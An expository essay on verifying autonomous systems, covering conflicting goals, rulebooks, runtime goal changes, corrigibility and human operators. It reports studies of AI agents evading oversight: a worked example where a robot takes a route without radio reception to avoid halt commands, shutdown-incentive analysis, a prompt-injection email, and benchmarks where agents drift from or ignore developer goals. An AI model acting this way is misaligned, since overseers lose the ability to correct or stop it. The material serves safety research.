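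A utility policy ranks every state, so the robot can always choose between them, but someone has to supply the numbers behind the ranking. No one can value 4.1 × 10¹⁵ arrangements of a hospital floor one at a time. Slides by IBM Research (2011) list three sources for the numbers: service-level agreements, contracts that define how good a service must be; questions about people's preferences; and simple templates. For the robot's ten goals, the simplest template gives each goal a value and adds up the values of the goals achieved. Designers then choose ten numbers instead of one for each of the 1,024 combinations. But this template cannot express that collecting a blood sample is worthless unless the robot also takes it to the laboratory.

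People have less planning to do when they specify goals instead of actions, and less still when they specify utilities, but each step requires them to know more exactly what they want. A utility policy contains no conflicts between goals because someone already settled them when choosing the numbers.

### When goals cannot all be met

Goals conflict in a state if no plan from that state achieves all of them. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues give an example from Singapore's official driving handbooks. One handbook advises drivers to leave a gap of one metre when they pass a parked vehicle, and another forbids them to cross a solid double white line. A driverless car that comes up behind a badly parked vehicle in a lane beside such a line cannot pass it and follow both handbooks.

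Suppose that the lane is 4 metres wide and each vehicle is 1.8 metres wide. Passing with a one-metre gap takes 4.6 metres, so the car cannot pass without breaking one of the rules. If the other driver will be back in 20 minutes, the car has three options:

| Option | Gap when passing now | Distance over the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Does not pass | None | 20 minutes |
| Squeeze past | 0.4 metres | None | None |
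| Cross the line | 1 metre | 0.6 metres | None |

The car has three goals: to get past now, to leave the gap, and to stay inside the line. It can achieve any two of them but not all three, so a designer who checked the goals in pairs would find no conflict. The conflict also depends on the state, since the same goals would be compatible in a lane 4.6 metres wide. They would also be compatible if the car only had to get past eventually, because it could then wait.

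Conflicts can also arise between requirements on separate components. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a vehicle whose components each had a sensible function. The planner produced a path, the steering controller limited how quickly the wheels could be steered at low speed, to protect the steering system, and the safety system braked hard if the vehicle strayed from its path and came too close to an obstacle. On a tight turn into traffic opposite a concrete barrier, the vehicle could not steer quickly enough to follow its path and drifted towards the barrier. The safety system then braked, which tightened the steering limit and made the turn harder. The vehicle could stutter in the middle of the junction. An analysis traced the fault to an unfortunate choice of parameters for the shape of the planned paths, so the three requirements were compatible under other settings.

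### Choosing which goals to pursue

Sifakis describes goal management as choosing a maximal set of compatible goals, meaning one to which no further goal can be added without conflict. The hospital robot can find such a set without checking all 1,024 subsets of its ten goals. It starts with an empty set, considers the goals one at a time, and keeps each goal it can achieve together with those already kept. A goal that fails its check would also fail later, because the set only grows. Ten checks are therefore enough, although each is a planning problem that state explosion can make very slow.

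A maximal set is not always the most valuable one. Suppose the robot has three tasks with the same deadline. Taking medicine to a ward is worth 5, fetching a blood sample is worth 4, and recharging is worth 3. The ward is at one end of the building and the sample and charger are at the other, so the robot can either deliver the medicine or do the other two tasks. If it considers the most valuable task first, it keeps the medicine and has to reject the rest. That set is maximal but worth only 5, while the other two tasks are worth 7 together. The gap would be larger if the medicine conflicted with nine other tasks, each worth 4 and all compatible with one another. The robot would then get 5 instead of 36.

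Finding the most valuable set of compatible goals is NP-hard, even if someone supplies a complete list of conflicts and each conflict involves only two goals. In a graph of the problem, each point is a goal weighted by its value, and each line joins two conflicting goals. The robot must find the heaviest set of points in which no two are joined. This is the maximum-weight independent set problem, which is NP-hard even when all weights are equal. That result follows from a list of hard problems that Richard Karp published in 1972. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm solves the problem quickly for every pattern of conflicts.

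The theorem hardly matters for ten goals, because a computer with the list of conflicts could try all 1,024 sets in less than a millisecond. It starts to matter when there are hundreds of goals and the conflicts have no helpful pattern. The robot's main difficulty is finding out which sets of goals it can achieve, because no one gives it the list. In the worst case, that could take solving 1,024 planning problems instead of ten.

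### Priorities and weights

Strict priorities remove the need to search all the subsets because they change what counts as best. No number of lower-ranked goals can make up for losing a higher-ranked one, so the robot can check its goals in order of rank and always end up with the best set by that standard. If medicine ranks first in the example above, medicine alone is the right answer, even though the other two tasks add up to 7.

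The blocked car's behaviour depends on the order of its goals. If staying inside the line and leaving the gap both rank above getting past, the car waits for 20 minutes. If getting past ranks first and the gap second, it crosses the line. If getting past ranks first and the line second, it passes 40 centimetres from the parked vehicle. Ranking the goals makes these choices easy to predict, but it ignores how badly the car breaks each rule. With the line ranked above the gap, the car would pass within a centimetre of the parked vehicle to avoid putting a tyre a centimetre over the line.

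Weighted utilities do take amounts into account. Suppose the car loses 1 point for each minute of delay, 5 for each 10 centimetres missing from the gap, and 4 for each 10 centimetres over the line. It would then lose 20 points by waiting, 24 by crossing the line and 30 by squeezing past, so it waits. If the other driver will be away for 30 minutes, the car crosses the line instead. Many people would find that reasonable, but the same calculation can also lead the car to accept danger to save time. If the penalty for a collision is 10,000 points, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision counts as 10 points, and the car will accept that risk to save 11 minutes.

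In his 2026 paper, Sifakis suggests combining norms with a value system. Norms, such as traffic rules, define what an agent may do. They do not physically stop the agent from breaking them, but it may face a sanction if it does. The value system weighs the costs, benefits and risks of the choices that remain. For a driverless car, safety might have the highest priority, while passengers' preferences set the weights of comfort and efficiency. This keeps comfort from outweighing safety, but it requires a threshold for what counts as safe, because every journey carries some risk and a car that put even the smallest reduction in risk above everything else would never set off.

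### Planning to break as little as possible

When goals conflict, ordinary synthesis reports only that no controller exists, which leaves a car that is already stuck without a plan. In *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*, Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013) instead attach a reward to each requirement, written as a formula in linear temporal logic, and look for the plan that satisfies the formulas with the greatest total reward.

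The rewards can reproduce strict priorities. If there are *n* formulas in order of importance, the designer gives formula *i* a reward of 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ. With ten formulas, the rewards run from 512 down to 1, and the first outweighs the other nine, which add up to 511. For the blocked car, the rewards might be 4 for getting past, 2 for always leaving the gap and 1 for never crossing the line. If the parked vehicle never moves in the model, crossing the line earns 6, squeezing past earns 5, and waiting earns 3.

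The obvious method runs a model checker on one subset of the formulas after another, which can take 2ⁿ runs for n formulas, or 1,024 runs for ten. Tůmová and colleagues need only one run of a modified model-checking algorithm. They build a single automaton with a layer for each formula. A path through the automaton may skip a layer, but it then earns no reward for that formula. As in ordinary model checking, the planner searches for a reachable loop, but it looks for the one with the most reward. The worst-case time still grows exponentially with the total length of the formulas.

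The method has two weaknesses on a real road. First, it assumes a deterministic model, in which the planner's choices alone determine what happens next. The planner doesn't control an oncoming car, so the plan guarantees its reward only if that car behaves exactly as the model predicts. Second, each formula earns either its full reward or none. Once one wheel touches the line, the blocked car loses its point for never crossing it, and returning to its own side earns nothing unless another formula rewards it.

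### Rulebooks

Censi and colleagues use violation scores that measure how severely an outcome breaks a rule. They define a rulebook as a finite set of these scores with an order of priority that may leave some pairs unranked. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-priority rule.

Censi and colleagues' own version of the blocked-car example ranks getting past the obstacle highest and path length lowest, but does not rank the gap between car and obstacle against lane keeping. Under this rulebook, any way past the obstacle is better than stopping behind it, and a shorter path across the line is better than a longer one. Squeezing past within the lane and crossing the line are incomparable, so the planner may do either. A designer or regulator can add the missing priority. When they ran the planner for their research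 vehicle, it crossed the line if the gap ranked higher and stayed in its lane if lane keeping ranked higher.

A planner that uses a rulebook never finds a task impossible, because however bad the options are, it chooses one that the rulebook does not rank below any other. Censi and colleagues tested this with an unavoidable collision. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, approaching at 1 metre per second. The car could brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needed about 12.9 metres to stop and would hit one of them. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike and minimised the speed of impact, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to brake. When the rulebook gave priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault, the car stayed in its lane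 and hit the vehicle that was driving on the wrong side.

The second rulebook allows a faster impact to avoid blame. The planner follows either order correctly, but a proof that it does would not show which order is right. Censi and colleagues think priorities concerning safety and liability should come from national or global regulations, after public debate, rather than from engineers.

Designers can also complete a rulebook in stages. Censi and colleagues prove that three kinds of change preserve all of a rulebook's existing strict preferences between outcomes. A designer may rank two rules that had no order, merge two rules of equal rank into one score (for example, a weighted sum), or add a new rule below all the others. A company could therefore start with rules that apply everywhere and refine them for each country. But the theorem does not cover a new rule inserted higher up, which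 may overturn earlier choices. Designers who forgot about farm animals can add that rule at the bottom, but a rule about a forgotten danger to human life belongs near the top, and they will have to check the car's behaviour again after adding it.

Ranked scores have the same weakness as strict priorities, because a tiny difference on a high rule outweighs any difference on a lower one. Rounding the scores reduces this problem. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a planner that sorts violations into discrete levels and packs them into one number, with the most important rule in the leading binary digits. Suppose each rule has four levels, which take two digits, and the gap ranks above lane keeping. Crossing the line might have level 0 for the gap and level 2 for the lane, which gives 0010, or 2. Squeezing past might have level 2 for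 the gap and level 0 for the lane, which gives 1000, or 8. The planner chooses the smaller number, which it can find with standard optimisation methods. Gaps in the same level count as equal, so a single centimetre rarely determines the choice. However, the designers have to rank every rule and choose where each level begins.

Conflicting goals therefore do not by themselves prevent verification. "The car always takes a path that its rulebook ranks best" is a precise requirement, and engineers can try to verify it as they would any other. They cannot verify that the rulebook includes everything people care about, or that it ranks its rules in the right order. Premise 2 is therefore strong when applied to incomplete specifications, but much weaker when applied to conflicting goals.

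### Several people with different objectives

A rulebook needs one order of priorities, but the people concerned may each have their own. In the chemical plant that Harel and colleagues describe, the owner and the manufacturer disagree about whether an urgent delivery justifies passing a stop sign. Voting does not always settle the order. Suppose that three people rank the blocked car's options. A passenger in a hurry ranks crossing the line first, squeezing past second and waiting third. The manufacturer ranks waiting first, crossing second and squeezing past third. The fleet's owner, who has paid fines for crossing lines, ranks squeezing past first, waiting second and crossing third. Two of the three prefer crossing to squeezing past, two prefer squeezing past to waiting, and two prefer waiting to crossing, so majority voting gives no consistent order. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that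 no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions, one of which is that no single person dictates the result.

A different line of research measures how much people have to communicate before they agree. In 2005 Scott Aaronson studied two people who start with the same beliefs, receive different information, and update rationally as they talk. However much each of them knows, they can bring their estimates of a quantity between 0 and 1 within ε of each other, with high probability, by exchanging at most on the order of 1/ε² bits. That is on the order of 100 bits for a tolerance of 0.1 and 10,000 bits for 0.01.

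Nayebi (2025), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, extends this approach to *N* participants, who may be people or machines, and *M* objectives. The participants must bring their estimates for every objective within a tolerance ε of one another, with probability at least 1 − δ. Nayebi proves a lower bound on the communication this takes, which rises with the number of objectives and the number of participants. Faster computers cannot reduce it. He concludes that encoding all human values in a machine is intractable, and that people have to agree on a smaller set of objectives or rank them.

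The bound is a worst-case result, so it does not rule out agreement in any particular system, and an actual group may need far less communication. Nayebi also gives procedures for reaching agreement, under assumptions about how the participants reason and communicate. A hospital settling ten goals among a few staff is a small case by these standards. In the model, disagreement is a difference between estimates, which more information can narrow. But two nurses may agree exactly on how late each delivery will be and still disagree about whose patient should come first.

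### Conflicting instructions to language-model agents

Software agents built on language models take instructions from several sources. A developer writes standing instructions, a user asks for something, and tools return web pages or emails that may also contain instructions. For example, a user may ask an agent to summarise her inbox, and one of the emails may contain an instruction to forward the rest to a stranger. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

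In 2024 Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a strict order of priority for conflicting instructions. The developer's instructions come first, then the user's, then anything in a tool's output. They trained the language model GPT-3.5 on examples of conflicts and their correct resolution. The model became much more resistant to attacks, including some kinds not included in its training.

Later tests found that models still followed this order unreliably. In 2025 Zhang and colleagues published IHEval, a set of 3,538 test cases across nine tasks where instructions from different sources either agree or conflict. Every model they tested did much worse when the instructions conflicted, and the best openly available model resolved only 48 per cent of the conflicts correctly. That year, Geng and colleagues tested six models on conflicts as simple as two incompatible formatting demands. The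 models often favoured one kind of demand over another, regardless of its source. Presenting an instruction as the view of an expert or a majority influenced them more than whether it came from the developer or the user.

Newer models have since replaced the ones in these tests, so the results do not show how often current agents fail. They do show that an agent may not follow the order of priority it is given. A planner with a rulebook compares scores, and its designers can prove that the higher-priority rule always takes precedence. A language model learns the order from examples, and its developers have to estimate from tests how often it will follow that order.

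## Changing the goals while the system is running

Premise 3 is that goals change during operation. If engineers know the new goals in advance, they can check them as well as the old ones. The switch is harder to check because the system starts pursuing the new goals from whatever state it reached while pursuing the old ones.

### Four kinds of change

An operator can give the hospital robot a new task, such as fetching a blood sample from a ward it has never visited, or change its priorities so that samples come before medicine. Neither changes the robot's invariant goals, so a proof that it never hits anyone still holds if the proof covered every route and every order of tasks.

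Revising a constraint is riskier. Suppose the hospital lowers the robot's speed limit from 1.5 to 0.5 metres per second while the robot is travelling at 1.5. The robot immediately breaks the new limit, although it could easily have obeyed it if it had started from rest.

The agent can also set itself a goal, such as recharging when its battery runs low. In the design that Sifakis described in 2018, the designers store a list of goals in the agent before it runs. If the agent only chooses from this list, the designers know every goal it could pursue, though they may not predict which one it will choose. In his 2026 paper, Sifakis separates an agent's mission from its goals and notes that the goals can change while the mission stays the same. An unchanged mission does not guarantee that a proof about the old goals holds for the new ones.

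### Counting the switches

The robot could switch from any of the 1,024 subsets of its ten goals to any of the other 1,023, which makes 1,047,552 possible switches, counting each direction separately. An eleventh goal would raise the number to 4,192,256. Each switch between subsets of the ten goals could also happen in any of the 4.1 × 10¹⁵ arrangements of the hospital floor, which gives about 4.3 × 10²¹ cases. A program that checked a billion cases a second would need 136,000 years to check them all.

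A program can do much less work than this, as with the tree of possible moves. For each set of goals, it can compute the states from which the robot can safely achieve them and the states the robot may pass through while pursuing them. A switch is safe if every state the robot may be in under the old goals is a safe starting state for the new ones. Checking this takes two calculations for each of the 1,024 sets and then about a million comparisons, and symbolic model checking may handle each comparison in a single operation. If a comparison fails, the switch is dangerous in some states, and engineers have to restrict when or how it happens.

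### The lift door

Suppose the robot is holding a lift's doors open for the 20 seconds a porter needs to push a patient's bed through. The lift is old, and its doors close on anything between them unless something holds them back. A resuscitation team needs the corridor, so an operator orders the robot to leave it within 10 seconds.

Engineers have checked both sets of goals against the rule that the doors must never close on anyone. Under the old goals, the robot follows the rule by holding the door until the bed is clear. To check the new goals, the engineers started the robot at many points along the corridor and showed that it could always reach an alcove in time. The robot was never holding a door in these checks, so it followed the rule under the new goals too.

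But if the order arrives when the bed is halfway through, the robot must either miss the deadline or let the doors close. If the software simply switches to the new controller, the robot drives off and the doors close on the patient.

Comparing the two sets of states would have revealed this fault, because the robot can reach this position under the old goals but cannot safely start the new ones from it. The comparison would have missed the fault if the new specification had lacked the rule about lift doors, which is easy to leave out because clearing a corridor does not normally involve a lift.

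### Waiting until nothing is half done

Jeff Kramer and Jeff Magee studied a similar problem in 1990, for distributed software whose components engineers had to replace without stopping the whole system. They described the system's work as transactions, which are exchanges between components that must finish once they have begun. A component is quiescent if it is not taking part in a transaction and will not start one, and if no other component has started or will start one that needs it. Engineers can then replace it without leaving a transaction unfinished. A component becomes quiescent after it and all the components that could call on it stop initiating transactions of their own and finish serving those already under way.

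Holding the door would count as a transaction between the robot and the porter. The robot would refuse new requests, wait for the bed to clear the doorway, and only then adopt its new goals.

This method assumes that designers have identified every transaction and that each one ends within a limited time. If the bed jams in the doorway, the robot never becomes quiescent. Even a short wait may be unacceptable when the new goal is urgent, and some machines have no idle state to wait for. A drone in flight, for example, has to stay in the air throughout the switch.

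### Computing the switch itself

Engineers can also synthesise the switch between goals. *Assured Mission Adaptation of UAVs* (Zudaire, Nahabedian and Uchitel, 2021) applies this approach, called dynamic controller update, to drones. In its opening example, a drone is patrolling at high altitude when its operators learn that a person in a red jacket is missing nearby. They want the drone to start searching at low altitude without first flying home for new software.

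The method divides the switch into four events. The first, hotSwap, is the arrival of the new controller. It is uncontrollable, because it can come at any point in the old mission. The new controller then chooses when to perform the other three: stopOld ends the guarantee of the old goals, reconfig changes the equipment or software, and startNew begins the guarantee of the new goals. A synthesis tool looks for a controller that meets four conditions:

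1. The old safety rules hold until stopOld.
2. The switch satisfies a transition requirement, which the engineers write.
3. The new goals hold from startNew onwards.
4. After hotSwap, the other three events all happen eventually.

A standard transition requirement is □(¬OldStopped ∨ NewStarted), which means at least one of the old and new sets of goals is in force at every moment. If both specifications include the rule about lift doors, this requirement is enough to protect the patient. The controller keeps the old goals in force until the bed is through, and the ten seconds for leaving the corridor start only at startNew, so the resuscitation team waits longer than the operator intended.

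If the new specification omits the rule, the same transition requirement allows the accident. The robot can start the new goals, stop the old ones and drive away, with some set of goals in force throughout. The engineers would have to add a requirement such as □(stopOld ⟹ ¬BedInDoorway), which forbids the robot from stopping its old goals while the bed is in the doorway. They would also have to assume that the bed eventually gets through. Without that assumption, no controller could satisfy the fourth condition, and the tool would report that none exists.

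Zudaire and colleagues give the example of a drone that carries three kinds of package between places A, B and C, and must never fly empty. During the flight, its operators add a fourth place and change the destinations. They cannot know where the drone will be when the new controller arrives, so the controller has to work from every position and load that the old mission allows. In one case, the drone is between C and A when the change arrives, and it delays the switch because of a weight requirement.

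By default, the old mission's unfinished tasks lapse when the new controller takes over. This is deliberate, because otherwise the drone could never abandon a delivery to do something more urgent. But a hospital robot carrying a blood sample might then no longer be required to deliver it. The transition requirement can preserve the task, but only if someone includes the task in it.

Engineers can use GR(1) synthesis for missions that repeatedly visit a set of targets. They must also supply models of the old and new environments and a function that maps each state of one to a state of the other.

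Dynamic controller update weakens Premise 3 as an argument against guarantees in general, because engineers can compute a guarantee for an unforeseen goal when the goal arrives. It supports the premise as a claim about design time, because they could not have computed that guarantee before they knew the goal.

### Preparing for changes in advance

Designers can do more of the work beforehand if they can predict roughly what will change. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) addresses safety constraints that operators revise while the system is running. A shield is a program that stops an agent from taking unsafe actions. The designers fix a list of basic safety conditions, and operators can later enforce any combination of them. A dynamic shield supplies the right ordinary shield for each combination, but it has none for a condition that was not on the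 list.

Another approach is to write requirements that tolerate change. In 2009 Jon Whittle and colleagues proposed RELAX, a language for requirements that a system may meet only partly in difficult circumstances. Its phrases include "as early as possible", "as many as possible" and "as close as possible to". The analyst also records what is uncertain in the environment and what the system can measure about it.

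RELAX defines these phrases with fuzzy logic, in which a requirement can be satisfied to any degree between 0 and 1. Suppose the robot should deliver medicine as close as possible to noon, and its designers let the degree of satisfaction fall steadily from 1 at noon to 0 at half past twelve. A delivery at ten past twelve then has a degree of 0.67. If an operator gives the robot an urgent errand, it can deliver the medicine slightly late without counting that as a failure.

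Designers have to decide in advance which requirements the system may relax, and "never touch a person" is presumably not one of them. RELAX helps when a goal becomes harder to achieve, but it does not supply a requirement for a task nobody anticipated.

### Agents that form their own goals

Researchers in goal-driven autonomy want agents to respond to surprises by choosing new goals. In 2010 Matthew Molineaux, Matthew Klenk and David Aha described such an agent and tested it in a naval strategy simulation. Its planner generates a plan and predicts the states that the plan will produce. The agent then repeatedly compares its observations with these predictions, tries to explain any discrepancy, forms a goal in response, and decides which of its goals to pursue next.

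The hospital robot might expect to advance one cell when its wheels turn. If the wheels turn but the robot doesn't move, that is a discrepancy. The robot might infer that the floor is wet, and form the goals of warning a cleaner and avoiding the area.

Each step can fail. The robot cannot detect a discrepancy in something it had no expectation about, such as a smell of smoke. It may also choose the wrong explanation and, for example, warn a cleaner when a child is holding it back. It also needs rules or learned knowledge that connect explanations to suitable goals. If the designers wrote all the rules, they can list and check the goals the robot might form. They cannot make such a list if the robot learns to form new kinds of goal, and Premise 3 then applies in full.

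### When an agent gains by preventing a change

All these methods assume that the agent will accept a change to its goals. But an agent that plans for its current goals may achieve them better by preventing the change.

Suppose the robot gets 10 points for a delivery and none if an operator halts it on the way. On its usual corridor there is a 20 per cent chance of being halted, so that route is worth 8 points on average. A detour through the basement loses 1 point for the extra time, but there is no radio reception there, so no halt command can reach the robot. The basement route is worth 9 points, and the planner chooses it. The points lead the robot to avoid supervision without any instruction to do so, provided that the planner's model includes the halt command and the gap in reception.

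One remedy is to give the robot points for being halted. If a halt earns 10 points, the corridor is worth 10 and the robot has no reason to take the detour. But the robot is also indifferent to whether its radio works, so it has no reason to report a fault. If a halt earns 12 points, the robot would gain by provoking one, perhaps by driving erratically.

In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues called an agent corrigible if it cooperates with people who correct it or shut it down. They wanted such an agent to shut down when told to, not prevent people from telling it to, not cause its own shutdown, build only agents that also obey, and otherwise pursue its normal goals. They analysed payoffs that make the agent indifferent to shutdown, and found that these gave it no incentive to keep the shutdown mechanism working or to build it into new agents.

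### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a different remedy in 2017. Their robot has no fixed goal of its own. It wants whatever the person wants, but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. Suppose that the action has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −20, and that the person knows which:

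| Robot's choice | If the action helps | If the action harms | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the person | 10 | 0 | 8 |

Waiting is best because the person allows the action only when it helps. If U is the action's value to the person, waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0), which is at least the average of U and at least 0. A robot that is certain the action helps gets 10 whether it acts or waits, so it gains nothing by leaving the switch alone.

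Human error weakens this result. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability *q* in either case, waiting is worth 8 − 12*q*, which is better than acting only if *q* is below one third. If the robot is 98 per cent sure that the action helps, waiting is better only if the person errs less than about 4 per cent of the time. If the robot is certain that the action helps, acting is better whenever the person has any chance of making an error.

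Eliezer Yudkowsky and other critics object that a robot that keeps learning what people want will lose the uncertainty that makes it defer. Ryan Carey pointed out in 2018 that a robot with a wrong model of people's wishes, or of their mistakes, can become confident and stop deferring when it is wrong. Losing the uncertainty might be harmless if the robot had learned correctly. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) cites a finding by Garber and colleagues that, when some information is hidden, giving the person more information can make the robot less willing to wait.

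### Proving that an agent will defer

Nayebi tries to get deference without relying on the robot's uncertainty. He first proves that no single reward, added up over time, can make an agent meet all of Soares's conditions in every environment where the agent can shut itself down or tamper with its reward, and where the reward wrongly counts some disasters as good.

His agent therefore has five separate utilities, in order of importance: waiting for permission, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The agent maximises their weighted sum, with weights far enough apart to act as priorities. For example, suppose the task utility lies between −10 and 10 and the weights are 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1. If the agent acts without permission instead of waiting, it loses 86 points on the first utility and could gain at most 85 from the last three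 combined.

For a single decision, the result holds exactly. The agent waits for permission whenever it can, regardless of what the person knows or how often they make mistakes. It therefore has to ask about every action, which would be a heavy burden on anyone supervising a delivery robot. Nayebi also proves that a corrigible agent can do more harm than good, and that an agent can be beneficial without being corrigible.

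He extends the guarantee to a series of decisions and to utilities that the agent has learned imperfectly, but this version is much weaker. The theorem requires safety margins, which depend on the gaps between the weights, to exceed a bound on what later rounds could contribute. Under the paper's definitions, this is possible only if the agent values a reward in the next round at less than a ninth of the same reward now. The bound on the probability of a violation then includes a factor of more than 400 million after ten rounds, so it is informative only if the learning and planning errors are tiny.

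Nayebi also considers an attacker who rewrites the agent. He proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. Given any program, an engineer could build an agent that idles while the program runs and does something forbidden if it stops. An algorithm that could decide whether every such agent is safe could also decide whether every program stops, which Turing proved impossible. It may still be possible to prove that a particular agent is safe.

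The problem becomes decidable if the check covers only a fixed number of steps. Nayebi states that a randomised algorithm can then solve it in polynomial time. That is doubtful, because his definition of "safe" requires the probability of a violation to be exactly zero. An agent could pick random values for the variables in a logical formula and misbehave only if those values satisfied it. Certifying this agent as safe would mean showing that the formula has no solution, and very few specialists expect a fast algorithm that does this for every formula. Sampling the agent's behaviour could show that violations are rare, but not that they are impossible.

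### Goal drift in language-model agents

A language-model agent usually receives its goal in a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. As the agent works, the text it processes grows to include records of its actions and messages from other sources. Goal drift is the agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal under these influences, when no one has authorised a change to that goal.

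Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured drift in a simulated investment fund. The agent had to maximise profit or minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, while receiving emails and news articles that argued for the other goal. The drift score is the drop in the share of the budget that went to suitable companies, compared with a run without this pressure, so a fall from 80 to 60 per cent gives a score of 0.2. When the prompt simply stated the goal, four models from 2024 scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when told to maximise profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when told to minimise emissions. A more emphatic prompt reduced drift significantly in every case.

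Arike and colleagues also told agents to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of the temporary goal. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in what it bought, although in the hardest conditions it was slightly slow to sell what it already held. Agents generally drifted more through inaction than through action. They often bought the right shares after the switch but kept the ones they had bought for the old goal, despite instructions to sell them.

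The models may drift because they imitate their own earlier behaviour. When the experimenters replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most drift disappeared. When they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with nonsense, drift grew with the number of nonsense replies. They treat this as only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

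Newer models resisted the same pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the simulation with ten random seeds per experiment. Every model except GPT-4o mini stayed at or near zero drift for 30 steps. The researchers then had the newer models take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Several adopted its behaviour, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a simulated emergency department, where the agents only had to order a queue of patients, most models recovered.

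Menon and colleagues also tested an authorised change. After each model had spent 15 steps maximising profit, the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt to minimising emissions, without announcing the edit in a new message. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while the version of Claude that reasons before answering usually switched. Announcing the change might get better results, but the experiment did not test this.

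An agent can also drift towards values it acquired in training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row and one rule to follow throughout, while comments in the code argued against the rule. In one experiment, the rule was to save time by skipping a security check. GPT-5 mini obeyed it at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking the rule in all ten runs. It did not drift this way when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed. Many people would prefer the secure code, but the same susceptibility to comments would let anyone who can edit them override the developer's instructions. The other two models in this experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1, rarely broke either rule.

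An agent may also notice a new goal but fail to achieve it. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) simulated customers who change their minds in conversations with banks, shops and airlines. An agent counted as having recovered if it acknowledged the new request and did not pass the customer to a person. On a set of new airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2 per cent of changes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79.2 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 48.6 per cent. Yet Claude scored higher than GPT-4o for completing the tasks, at 69.9 per cent against 59.5.

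In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents during 165 website tasks, usually 60 per cent of the way through, to add, correct or withdraw a requirement. When the user added a requirement, the best of the six models, Claude Opus 4.5, completed 55 per cent of the tasks, and the weakest completed about 23 per cent. Opus met the user's final request in only 13 per cent of cases when it was not told about the added requirement, so it was clearly using the new information. The comparison does not show how many failures the interruption caused, because the agents in the uninterrupted runs never received the full request. The updates also never invalidated work already done, so the benchmark does not test cases like the lift door, where abandoning the old task halfway does harm.

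## Human operators as part of the system

Premise 4 is that people's behaviour is part of the system and is hard to model. Engineers can avoid part of this problem by proving that a system stays safe whatever people tell it to do. If the hospital robot refuses any command that would drive it into someone, its designers do not have to predict which commands its operator will give. But this does not work when safety depends on the operator doing something, such as noticing a fault or taking over in time, because refusing unsafe commands does not help if the operator fails to give a necessary one.

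### Approving, supervising and sharing

An operator who approves actions sees each one before the robot carries it out. If she is away from her desk, the robot waits, which is usually safe but slow. A robot that chose an action every tenth of a second would need 288,000 approvals in an eight-hour shift, so in practice she would approve whole plans, such as a route to the ward, and leave the steps to the robot.

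A supervising operator lets the robot act and intervenes if something looks wrong. Her silence counts as consent, so the robot carries on when she is away from her desk. One person can supervise more robots this way, but she has to notice problems herself.

When an operator and a robot share a task, each controls part of it. For example, a porter might steer a heavy robot through a crowded doorway while the robot controls the braking. The two can work against each other. If the robot brakes for a child the porter cannot see, he might think it is stuck and push harder.

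Giving a machine more autonomy does not always leave people with less to do. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) compares ten ways of combining people and machines, and rates one of them as high in both autonomy and human involvement. In that arrangement, people and autonomous agents have distinct roles and depend on each other.

### What a person adds to the model

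Suppose the robot's designers describe its operator with only three variables: whether she is watching, which of four modes she thinks the robot is in, and how many whole seconds, from 0 to 10, she would take to respond. These variables have 88 possible combinations, so including the operator raises the number of states from 4.1 × 10¹⁵ to about 3.6 × 10¹⁷.

The bigger difficulty is that the robot cannot observe any of the three variables. As with a trolley behind a closed door, it has to allow for every combination that fits what it has seen so far, and 88 combinations have about 3 × 10²⁶ subsets. A camera that tracks the operator's gaze would help with the first variable, but people can look at a screen without taking it in.

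The operator also changes in response to the robot. If she has watched it for a year without seeing a fault, she will probably check it less often. So an assumption about her attention may be true when engineers verify the system and later become false because the system works so well.

Topcu and colleagues warn that coordination between a system and its operator can itself cause dangerous failures. In *Grand Challenges in Resilience*, Bagchi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019) rated verification with a human in the loop as "nascent", meaning that little work had been done on it.

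### Mode confusion

In many machines, the same command has different effects in different modes. Mode confusion occurs when the operator is mistaken about which mode the machine is in. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) analyses a case from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators.

One crew had permission to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude on the autopilot, which armed a function called altitude capture. While capture is armed, the pilot can change the speed or rate of the climb and the aircraft will still level off at the chosen altitude. But as the aircraft gets close, the autopilot switches to a separate mode to level off and disarms capture. If the pilot then selects a new rate of climb, the autopilot resumes the climb and no longer stops at the chosen altitude.

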